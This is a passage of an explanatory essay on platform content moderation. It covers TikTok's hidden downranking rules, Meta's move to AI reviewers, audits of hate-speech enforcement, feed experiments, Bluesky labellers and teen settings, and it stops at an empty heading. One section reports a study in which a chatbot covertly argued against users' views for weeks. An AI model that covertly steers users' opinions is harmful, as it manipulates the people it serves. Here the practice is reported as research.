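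TikTok limited the audience for disabled users' videos without telling them. It later admitted that the policy was a mistake, and said it had been meant as a temporary response to bullying. Even if that was the intent, the policy punished the likely victims and did nothing to restrict the bullies.

In March 2020 The Intercept, an American news site, published further instructions that were harder to defend. Moderators had to keep videos out of the main feed if the person on screen had an "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks" or too many wrinkles, or if the setting was a slum or a run-down house. The stated reason was that new users would find such videos less attractive and might not stay.

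A TikTok spokesman told The Intercept that these rules were another early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying, and that the company had already dropped them. The document did not mention bullying, and The Intercept's sources said the rules had been in use until at least late 2019. Nobody outside the company could check how many users they had affected. TikTok announced a "transparency center" and a council of outside advisers that month.

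None of the hidden videos promoted a bad attitude, but the rules still shaped the values that the feed as a whole promoted, because a platform that hides ordinary bodies and poor homes will tend to show thin people in expensive rooms. Researchers now worry about how such a feed affects teenagers. People who want a platform to correct the values in its feed are relying on the company that may have introduced them.

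### Meta's retreat in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, instead of scanning for every kind. The company would act on milder violations only after a user reported them. It would also raise the confidence threshold its filters had to meet before removing content. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he calls this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer innocent people's posts.

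Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the estimate excludes large spam attacks. To reduce the errors, Meta turned off some of its worst-performing systems, raised the scores others needed to act, and sometimes required several layers of review. It says it halved mistakes in the United States within about three months, and by August it claimed a cut of more than 75%.

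Worldwide figures followed in December, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. The company stressed, correctly, that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand items posted, but people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's count of wrongly flagged items as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together over half a million a day.

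Meta's own staff or contractors decide which removals were correct by labelling samples against the company's rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the precision figure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement. Precision tends to rise when a company removes only the most obvious violations, so a higher score doesn't prove that Meta's systems have got better at distinguishing violations from acceptable posts.

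The other half of the trade-off is how much harmful content stayed up. Meta estimates this as "prevalence", the percentage of all views that went to violating content. Its reports usually describe prevalence as consistent in most areas, with a few exceptions. One exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, but each report compares the latest figures with those from the previous period, which hides how far its prevalence has moved over time.

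| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
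| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share of views containing such material roughly tripled in eighteen months and is now about one in 500. Meta's explanations are plausible, and changes in labelling make the early and late figures hard to compare. But Meta attributed part of the first rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

The figures for hate are less informative. In June 2026 a Meta spokesman said that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not risen during 2025, but fewer statements have counted as violations since Meta loosened its rules in January 2025.

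The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used its own definitions instead. It compared the six months before the change with the six months after, using nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports about 1,800 threats before the change and 7,600 after.

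The centre used an AI classifier that was about 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, so the exact counts are doubtful. But if the classifier made the same mistakes in both periods, those mistakes alone would not produce a fourfold rise. Meta also began showing people more political posts, and a new president took office, which may also have contributed. Without a comparison group, such as politicians' pages on a platform that kept its old rules, we can't tell how much of the rise came from weaker enforcement.

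In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, analysed 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and blamed Meta's new policy for an increase in antisemitic abuse. Meta answered that its old rules would have allowed all but one of the comments ADL quoted, according to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*. If Meta is right, those comments suggest that people were writing more abuse or that the old rules were too weak, not that the new rules let the abuse through.

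After changing its moderation policy, Meta probably did make fewer wrongful removals and leave more abuse online, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Almost all the evidence for fewer wrongful removals comes from Meta, and much of the evidence for more abuse comes from groups that opposed the change.

### Meta's move to AI reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the review work it paid outside firms to do. Meta (2026) promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, including appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled.

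In early results, one of Meta's AI systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By the middle of the year, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), language models had also helped to cut the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. These are all explicit harms. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems understand slang, code words and niche subcultures, but it gives results only for scams, solicitation and impersonation.

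By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and the switch alone may have changed some verdicts.

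On 25 November 2026 the Guardian reported that Meta employees were worried about the company's moderation and described "skeleton teams" with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one employee who said that even people with a contact inside Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help.

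The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the group counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. However, the group can count only the cases it hears about, and more people may have started contacting it. The figures also don't show whether a person or a machine took down each account.

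Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that users could appeal. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how many mistakes the systems or the humans made. They also average over all the content tested. For example, human reviewers might get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, 60 of them on scams and nudity and 40 on satire and political argument. An AI system that made 37 mistakes on the first group and 50 on the second would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 25% more on satire and political argument, which is roughly what the employees described.

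The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions Meta makes. If AI makes decisions cheaper and Meta therefore makes 20% more of them, a 13% lower error rate would still produce about 4% more mistakes. Meta also didn't say in its reply which humans were in the comparison. Outperforming a contractor who has a few seconds per post is much easier than outperforming a specialist who speaks the language and has time to look at the account.

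Some of the evidence favours Meta. At the end of June 2026 its overall precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so wrongful removals did not become a larger share of the total as AI took over, and on Instagram the share fell. The employees could still be right about satire or Arabic, because scams and nudity may dominate a global average. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing its test results by language and rule.

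Appeals might correct the remaining mistakes if people decided them. But in July, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only through more AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in March. If a model misreads a joke, the AI reviewing the appeal may misread it too, particularly if it is the same model.

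York and McSherry think the wider shift to automated moderation is irreversible. In 2020 EFF asked platforms to treat their pandemic-era automation as temporary, but it has become permanent. They accept that automation can spare poorly paid people from watching horrific material all day, although the people who label training data face similar material. York and McSherry think automated systems predictably fail at complex judgements about language, culture and identity, and the first remedy they propose is to use software to assist human moderators instead of replacing them.

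### Do errors rise when rules need more interpretation?

The best test is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which audited Twitter using all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the platform. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them in eight languages, and the researchers checked five months later which were still online. They sampled tweets at random instead of collecting complaints, so they could compare categories fairly.

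Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 points more likely to disappear, depending on the method. About 80% of hateful tweets were still up, and some of the others had probably disappeared for reasons unrelated to hate, such as users deleting their own posts.

We would expect this pattern if interpretation causes errors, and the researchers' tests of classifiers also suggest that it does. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. The classifiers also confused quoting hate with expressing it. GPT-5.1, a much newer language model, found most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others.

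But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Twitter was no better at removing violent hate than other hate. Several tweets stayed online even though they openly called for mass violence. In India in 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements that insulted Muslims or called for killing them, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. It approved three more after small changes. Facebook also missed anti-Muslim incitement in Sri Lanka before the 2018 riots, when it had only two people to review posts in Sinhala.

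Tonneau and colleagues blame the allocation of resources. Their classifiers were unreliable at deciding whether a tweet was hateful but good at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human reviewers could concentrate on a small share of tweets. In a simulation using the numbers of moderators that platforms have reported, this approach prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, which the company could have afforded.

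A platform that moderated values could sort posts in the same way, but its reviewers would have a harder job. Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as hate, even with a published definition, and agreed more on the extreme cases. Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog of obvious threats, but it can't resolve borderline cases that have no agreed answer, and a values rule would probably produce many of those.

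Hiring more reviewers would not have fixed the Covid-19 and TikTok cases either, because moderators caused the harm by following the rules correctly. An error rate measures how well decisions match a rule, so if TikTok had audited its moderators in 2019, hiding a wrinkled face would have counted as correct.

### What the known cases hide

People discover a moderation mistake when someone affected by it can see it and has an audience. YouTube's creators had audiences, and they could check for mistakes by switching on Restricted Mode and looking for their own videos. TikTok's users had no such switch. A woman whose videos stopped spreading because of her wrinkles would have assumed that nobody liked them, and would have kept believing this for years if nobody had leaked TikTok's rules.

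Some of the harmful posts that moderators miss are easier to notice than others. A threat against a senator ends up in a report, while the same threat in Sinhala may go unnoticed until there is a riot. Correct decisions almost never make the news, so the famous failures show which mistakes are possible but not how common they are.

Random samples avoid this problem, but they exist for few kinds of moderation. Twitter's audit covered removals and could test for downranking only indirectly, through the number of likes and replies a post received. Meta's precision figures cover only what it took down. Neither source would reveal whether platforms have been quietly downranking posts for expressing attitudes they disapprove of.

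AI may make such rules harder to discover. TikTok had to give its instructions to many moderators, any of whom could leak them to a journalist. A company that puts the same instructions in a model's prompt needs to show them to only a few engineers.

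## Can moderating values shift public opinion?

A hidden moderation rule about attitudes shrinks some people's audience. Critics of values moderation fear that such rules could also change what a whole population thinks, perhaps without anyone at the company intending it. Supporters hope the rules can change opinion for the better. Researchers have run large experiments to test how much feeds, chatbots and censorship change opinions, but nearly all of these experiments deal with politics, not with attitudes to family, food or work.

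### How a lean can arise by accident

Suppose that people on each side of an issue write 50 million borderline posts, and that both sides' posts are equally acceptable under the rules. If an AI moderator removes 5% of one side's posts and 3% of the other's, the first side loses 2.5 million posts and the second loses 1.5 million, a difference of a million. This could happen without anyone intending it. The people who labelled the training examples may have found one side's phrasing ruder, or the model may have learned to associate one side's vocabulary with objectionable content, as YouTube's software probably did with the word "gay".

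Human reviewers are biased too, but in different directions. Suppose 1,000 reviewers split the same work equally, and each typically has a gap of 2 percentage points between the two sides, some favouring one and some the other. If their biases are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical gap in the total is $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.06 percentage points. That is about 32,000 posts instead of a million.

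Real reviewers' leans aren't independent, because many of them live in the same city and all of them follow the same guidance. If $\sigma$ is one reviewer's typical gap, $n$ is the number of reviewers and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two reviewers' leans, the typical gap in the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the gap rises to about 0.64 points, or 320,000 posts, and hiring more reviewers would hardly reduce it. If a single model makes every decision, the gap stays at the full 2 points. But a company can measure one model's lean by giving it matched posts from each side, and can then correct it everywhere at once, which it can't do with a thousand people.

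A million posts also makes little difference to the overall balance. The first side's share of the borderline posts falls from 50% to 49.5% (47.5 million out of 96 million), and few readers would change their minds over that.

The lean could grow if creators adapt to it. In an extreme case, suppose every removal discourages someone from writing another post like it, so each side posts only as much as survived the previous round. After 12 rounds, the first side would have 27 million posts and the second 34.7 million, reducing the first side's share to 44%. There is little evidence that people respond this strongly. In the Nextdoor trials described earlier, making offensive content less visible did not significantly change how much people posted. But creators who live on advertising income have more reason to respond than Nextdoor users do, and they may soften their views or change the subject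 instead of posting less.

Users are unlikely to correct a lean they don't notice. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down some participants' feeds on X, an average of 85 posts per person per day. Asked afterwards whether the researchers' browser extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes nobody had made. The 74% includes control groups whose feeds had stayed the same, so it is an imprecise measure of how many people miss downranking. Still, hardly anyone seems to have worked out what the extension was doing.

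### What people come across

Small obstacles can keep most people away from information without a ban. In *Censored*, a book about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018) argues that even easily evaded censorship can be very effective. She describes two methods in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*. "Friction" makes material harder to find, for example by slowing down websites or rearranging search results. "Flooding" buries it under distracting posts. Both work because most internet users are impatient, and neither makes the censorship obvious.

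Visible censorship is more likely to backfire. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) argue that when a government suddenly blocks something people are used to having, many of them learn how to get it back. After China blocked Instagram in September 2014, downloads of software for evading the block increased. The new users soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political websites, according to Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

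Downranking is also a form of friction. But friction on one platform should have less effect in the United States than in China, because American users can open another app, while Chinese users meet similar obstacles on every domestic service.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang randomly gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship for 18 months, starting in 2015. Nearly half of the students who received only the tools never used them. Fewer than 5% used them to read foreign news, according to a summary by Stanford's SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

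Other students also received four months of encouragement through newsletters about foreign websites and news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the New York Times's Chinese edition rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, rather than feared it or lacked interest in it. If that is right, people whose feeds leave out a point of view may not miss it, and a platform can infer very little from a lack of complaints.

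Western feeds can also change much of what people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the posts that X's algorithm chose for its users in 2023 with what the same users would have seen in a chronological feed. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts by political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones 3% more likely.

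### Feelings towards opponents

Piccardi's experiment on X is the closest to a trial of values moderation by AI. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that the researchers consider dangerous to democracy, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased judgement of facts. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of them. Most of these attitudes could be expressed without breaking a rule against explicit harm. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds met the standard, so a platform that adopted it would downrank a large part of ordinary political argument.

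In the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. After three days with normal feeds, some participants saw far fewer hostile posts for a week, and others saw about 11 extra a day. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of change in American feelings between the parties.

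Both effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were also less angry and sad while scrolling, by about five and four points out of 100, but this difference disappeared by the final survey.

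An exploratory analysis linked colder feelings in particular to posts that expressed hatred of the other party, opposed cooperation with it or judged facts in a biased way. Someone who urges her party to reject a compromise may have a good argument, so a platform might have to downrank some legitimate opinions to get the full benefit.

### Opinions

The first large feed experiments found no significant effect on opinions. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

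In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users, also for three months. They downranked everything from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's politics, which cut such content from 54% of what people saw to 36%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a similar result from an experiment with more than 60,000 users, some of whom saw no political advertisements for the last six weeks of the campaign.

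Meta could not block publication, but it influenced which questions the academics asked. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). He also called the studies rigorous.

Researchers usually report effects on opinion in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of that size or larger, and most of their estimates were below 0.03.

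The X study found an effect of about 0.12. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize Republican issues such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and their hostility to the other party did not change.

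Users who switched the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, did not become more liberal. This may explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect, since they also removed something from the feeds of long-time users. On X, the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. But only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect of switching the algorithm on also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were probably more inclined to agree with what they saw.

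X's algorithm may favour conservatives without anyone intending it, as a side effect of promoting whatever attracts attention. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners, but they can't show what the company intended in 2023.

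Covert argument by a chatbot had even less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

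The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero. Although the researchers tried to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. Among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

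A feed can reach people more easily than a chatbot because it can show a video about marriage to a user who hasn't mentioned marriage. But an AI moderator that removes and reorders posts doesn't argue with anyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did, mainly because the systems could produce so much information so quickly. That advantage and the 21-point shift come from open conversation, so they are weak evidence about the effects of downranking.

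The Beijing students changed more than the people in most of these studies. Those who got both the tools and the encouragement became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. When all the study's measures of knowledge, beliefs and plans are combined, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The news these students read was entirely new to them and relevant to their own futures, and the experiment lasted a year and a half.

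| Experiment | What people came across | Feelings towards opponents | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues: 23,377 people, three months | A third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues: 1,256 people, one week of changed feeds | 91% less exposure to hostile posts in one group, 23% more in the other | 2.1 degrees warmer; 2.5 degrees colder | Not measured |
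| Gauthier and colleagues: 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, seven weeks | More conservative and activist posts, less news | No significant effect | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Velez and colleagues: 3,160 people, eight weeks | 60% of the covert group encountered the subject | Not measured | 0.034 (covert) and 0.36 (open) |
| Chen and Yang: 1,800 students, 18 months | Foreign news, but only with encouragement | Not measured | About 0.2, including knowledge and plans |

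### What years of filtering might do

Nyhan and colleagues say plainly that their experiment can't capture effects that build up over years. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a changed feed pushes opinion by the same amount every week, and that a share $d$ of the accumulated effect fades each week. If an experiment measures an effect $E$ after $T$ weeks, the effect will eventually level off at

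$$L = \frac{E}{1-(1-d)^T}$$

The effect in the X result was 0.12 after seven weeks. If half of the effect fades each week, it has already levelled off at about 0.12. If only 1% fades each week, it will eventually approach 1.8, enough to move an average person past 96% of the population. An effect that large is hard to believe, but a seven-week experiment can't rule it out.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how quickly shifts in opinion fade. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, a loss of about 16% a week. At that rate the X effect would level off at about 0.17, which is still modest. The weekly surveys in their main experiment also showed no sign that the effect was growing. But the side experiment covered only one topic and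 one set of conversations. Shifts in opinion may fade more slowly if people have begun to follow accounts that reinforce them, as they did on X.

Experiments also change a few people's feeds while their friends, newspapers and politicians stay the same. If a platform changed everyone's feed at once, people would pass the effects on to one another. When a Beijing student read about a censored event on a foreign news site, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In a simulation based on these results, giving every student the tools alone would not have spread the news through the student population, but adding the encouragement would have informed nearly all of them, including those who never read foreign news themselves. Changing everyone's feed might also provoke a backlash or send people to a competitor, which would make the total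 effect smaller than the experiments suggest.

The participants were nearly all adults, and many had used these services for years before the experiments. The results therefore can't show how a filtered feed affects a 13-year-old who has never had any other kind. The opinions that changed on X were about current events, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift. No experiment described here tested views about having children or leaving a partner. Those views could be as hard to change as party loyalty, or they could be easier to change because many people have never heard anyone argue about them.

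### Small effects weaken both cases

On this evidence, an accidental 2-point lean in removals is unlikely to determine what a country thinks about marriage. For the same reason, downranking the pregnancy clip and thousands like it is also unlikely to make young men more responsible. In Piccardi's experiment, removing hostile posts warmed people's feelings by about as much as adding such posts cooled them, so a platform that can improve attitudes slightly this way can also worsen them by about as much.

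Critics can reply that small shifts sometimes matter. If 50.5% of voters support a proposal, persuading one voter in a hundred to switch from support to opposition is enough to defeat it. A platform could do this only if most voters used it and nobody pushed in the other direction, but a dominant platform in a close election might nearly meet those conditions.

Supporters can reply that a few people may be seriously harmed even when the average barely changes. If fasting videos led one viewer in 500 to starve herself, the effect would barely show in a survey of attitudes to food, but the platform would have an excellent reason to act. This is a good argument for limiting the fasting video, if someone shows that the harm is real. It doesn't apply to the no-children essay, because the supposed damage there is many people changing their minds, which opinion surveys can measure.

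Moderating values has a much larger and better established effect on what people see than on what they think, and this effect matters even when opinions stay the same. A teenager who sees fewer fasting videos may have a better evening, whatever she thinks of fasting. A couple who never see the essay about not having children lose the chance to consider it, even if they would have rejected it. Letting users choose the values in their feeds would let the teenager and the couple decide what they see.

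## What can be done besides removing content or leaving it alone?

Unlike most platforms, Bluesky gives users some of the tools they need to choose the values in their feeds. It separates judging posts from hiding them. Accounts called labellers, which a person, a charity or a company can run, attach labels such as "rude" or "spam" to posts. Each user decides which labellers to subscribe to, and whether a label should hide a post, cover it with a warning or just add a badge. Bluesky ran the only labeller until March 2024, when it let anybody start one, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

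A charity for people with eating disorders could label videos that praise fasting, and a church could label essays against having children. The labels would affect only people who had subscribed to them. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) calls this approach "stackable". A subscriber who thinks the charity labels too much can unsubscribe from its labels without leaving the network. But many people who would want the charity's labels may never hear of them.

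Bluesky's own labeller applies to everyone by default. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited its work in 2025. They agreed with 84% of the labels they checked, but in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the labeller had caught only 22% of those they thought harmful. The 22% is a rough estimate because a sample that size contains only a few dozen violations. Labels for pornography typically appeared after seven seconds, while labels for rudeness took more than eight days, by which time most readers had probably already seen the post. A charity that judged attitudes by hand might be just as slow, though a language model could help.

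Bluesky also runs labellers for five countries, including Germany, Turkey and Russia, to comply with national law. Each applies to users who connect from that country, and they can't change its settings. The Turkish labeller had issued only 31 labels and the German one 68, but a government that wanted more content labelled could use the same mechanism.

A filter protects only the person who uses it. Worshippers who hide the coded post are no safer if the people it invites to the mosque can still read it. A girl with an eating disorder may also want more fasting videos, so she may not choose to filter them out.

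### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave X users a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, the set used in the study of TikTok influencers described earlier. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. If $v_k$ is a post's rating on value $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight between −1 and 1 that the user gives that value, the post's score is

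$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k$$

and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose the model gives the fasting video 5 for achievement and 2 for independent action, the no-children essay 5 for independent action, and a friend's graduation photo 6 for achievement, with 0 for everything else.

| User and settings | Fasting video | No-children essay | Graduation photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering patient: achievement −1 | −5 | 0 | −6 |
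| Athlete: achievement +1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Traditional parent: tradition +1, independent action −1 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Student: independent action +1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The essay moves down in the parent's feed and up in the student's, and neither person's choice affects the other. The sliders work less well for the patient. They move the fasting video down, but they move her friend's graduation photo down further, because no slider separates healthy ambition from starvation. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension with a searchable library of values, which might offer her a closer match. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest letting people state their wishes in ordinary language, and "show me less about fasting" would suit her better than any slider.

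The ratings also don't distinguish a post that contradicts a value from one that has nothing to do with it, since both may score 0. Someone who turns up "responsibility" therefore can't push the pregnancy clip below a picture of a cat.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side and had to pick the one ranked by a value they held strongly. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one, 62% of the time. The sliders therefore make a difference that people can notice, but each person used them in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would keep using such a feed or be better off with it.

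People who choose the values in their feeds may also stop seeing other people's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can raise or lower a value compared with other users. This limit would keep some dissent in the parent's feed, but also some fasting videos in the patient's.

If a company instead sets the same weights for everyone, the formula becomes values moderation, with the mostly small effects on attitudes described earlier.

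### Settings for teenagers

In October 2025 Meta gave Instagram's teenage users in four countries a default "13+" setting, inspired by film ratings, and in June 2026 it extended the setting worldwide and to Facebook and Messenger. Parents can choose a stricter version. Meta writes the categories, though it asks parents to rate sample posts and has collected more than 15 million ratings. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), fewer than 2% of the Facebook posts recommended to teenagers were considered inappropriate by most parents in an April survey. A post that 45% of parents objected to would not count towards that figure, and the parents came from only four English-speaking countries.

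Meta also reports that nine in ten teenagers have stayed in the default setting. This is weak evidence that they like it, since they need a parent's permission to loosen it.

The results of tests on whether such settings work depend partly on who paid for them. Alice, a safety company that Meta commissioned, found 68% less mature content on teenagers' Instagram accounts than on an unnamed competitor's. It used Meta's guidelines to decide what was mature, and a comparison with a competitor doesn't show how much mature content remained on Instagram. An earlier test for child-safety groups found that only eight of 47 Instagram safety tools worked effectively, according to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) calls the measures "woefully ineffective". The earlier test came before the 13+ setting and examined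 tools rather than the amount of mature content, so both results could be right.

Alice also found that Meta restricted videos of people riding on the outside of trains but not on the outside of cars, and Meta then added cars. A list of specific dangers will always have gaps like this, but they are easier to describe and close than gaps in a rule against "unhealthy values".

Meta is still testing the measure most relevant to the fasting video, a limit on how many posts about nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety a teenager sees in one go. PPC Land (2026) points out that this means detecting a sequence of acceptable posts instead of one bad post. Because the limit depends only on a post's subject, it would avoid most of the errors that values classifiers make. However, it might hold back a doctor's video about the dangers of fasting because the girl had already seen several posts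 about food. The 13+ setting probably wouldn't restrict the no-children essay, because a film in which a character argues against having children can easily be suitable for 13-year-olds.

Age settings work only if a platform can identify its teenage users. On 9 November 2026, Meta said it would use AI worldwide to find Instagram users who are probably 13 to 17 but registered as adults, and it expects to move millions more into teenage settings, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026). Meta will also use the technology more on Facebook and Threads, Holt (2026) reports in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*.

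Software that estimates age from behaviour will sometimes mistake adults for teenagers. If it checked 500 million adults and was wrong about 1% of them, five million people would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's feed. The alternative is to make everybody prove their age. In *Jillian York's Techdirt Profile*, York criticises Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s, arguing that people of all ages would have to prove how old they are and that no reliable method protects their privacy. Estimating age from behaviour spares most adults from handing over documents, but the company has to analyse their activity.

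### Warnings instead of refusals

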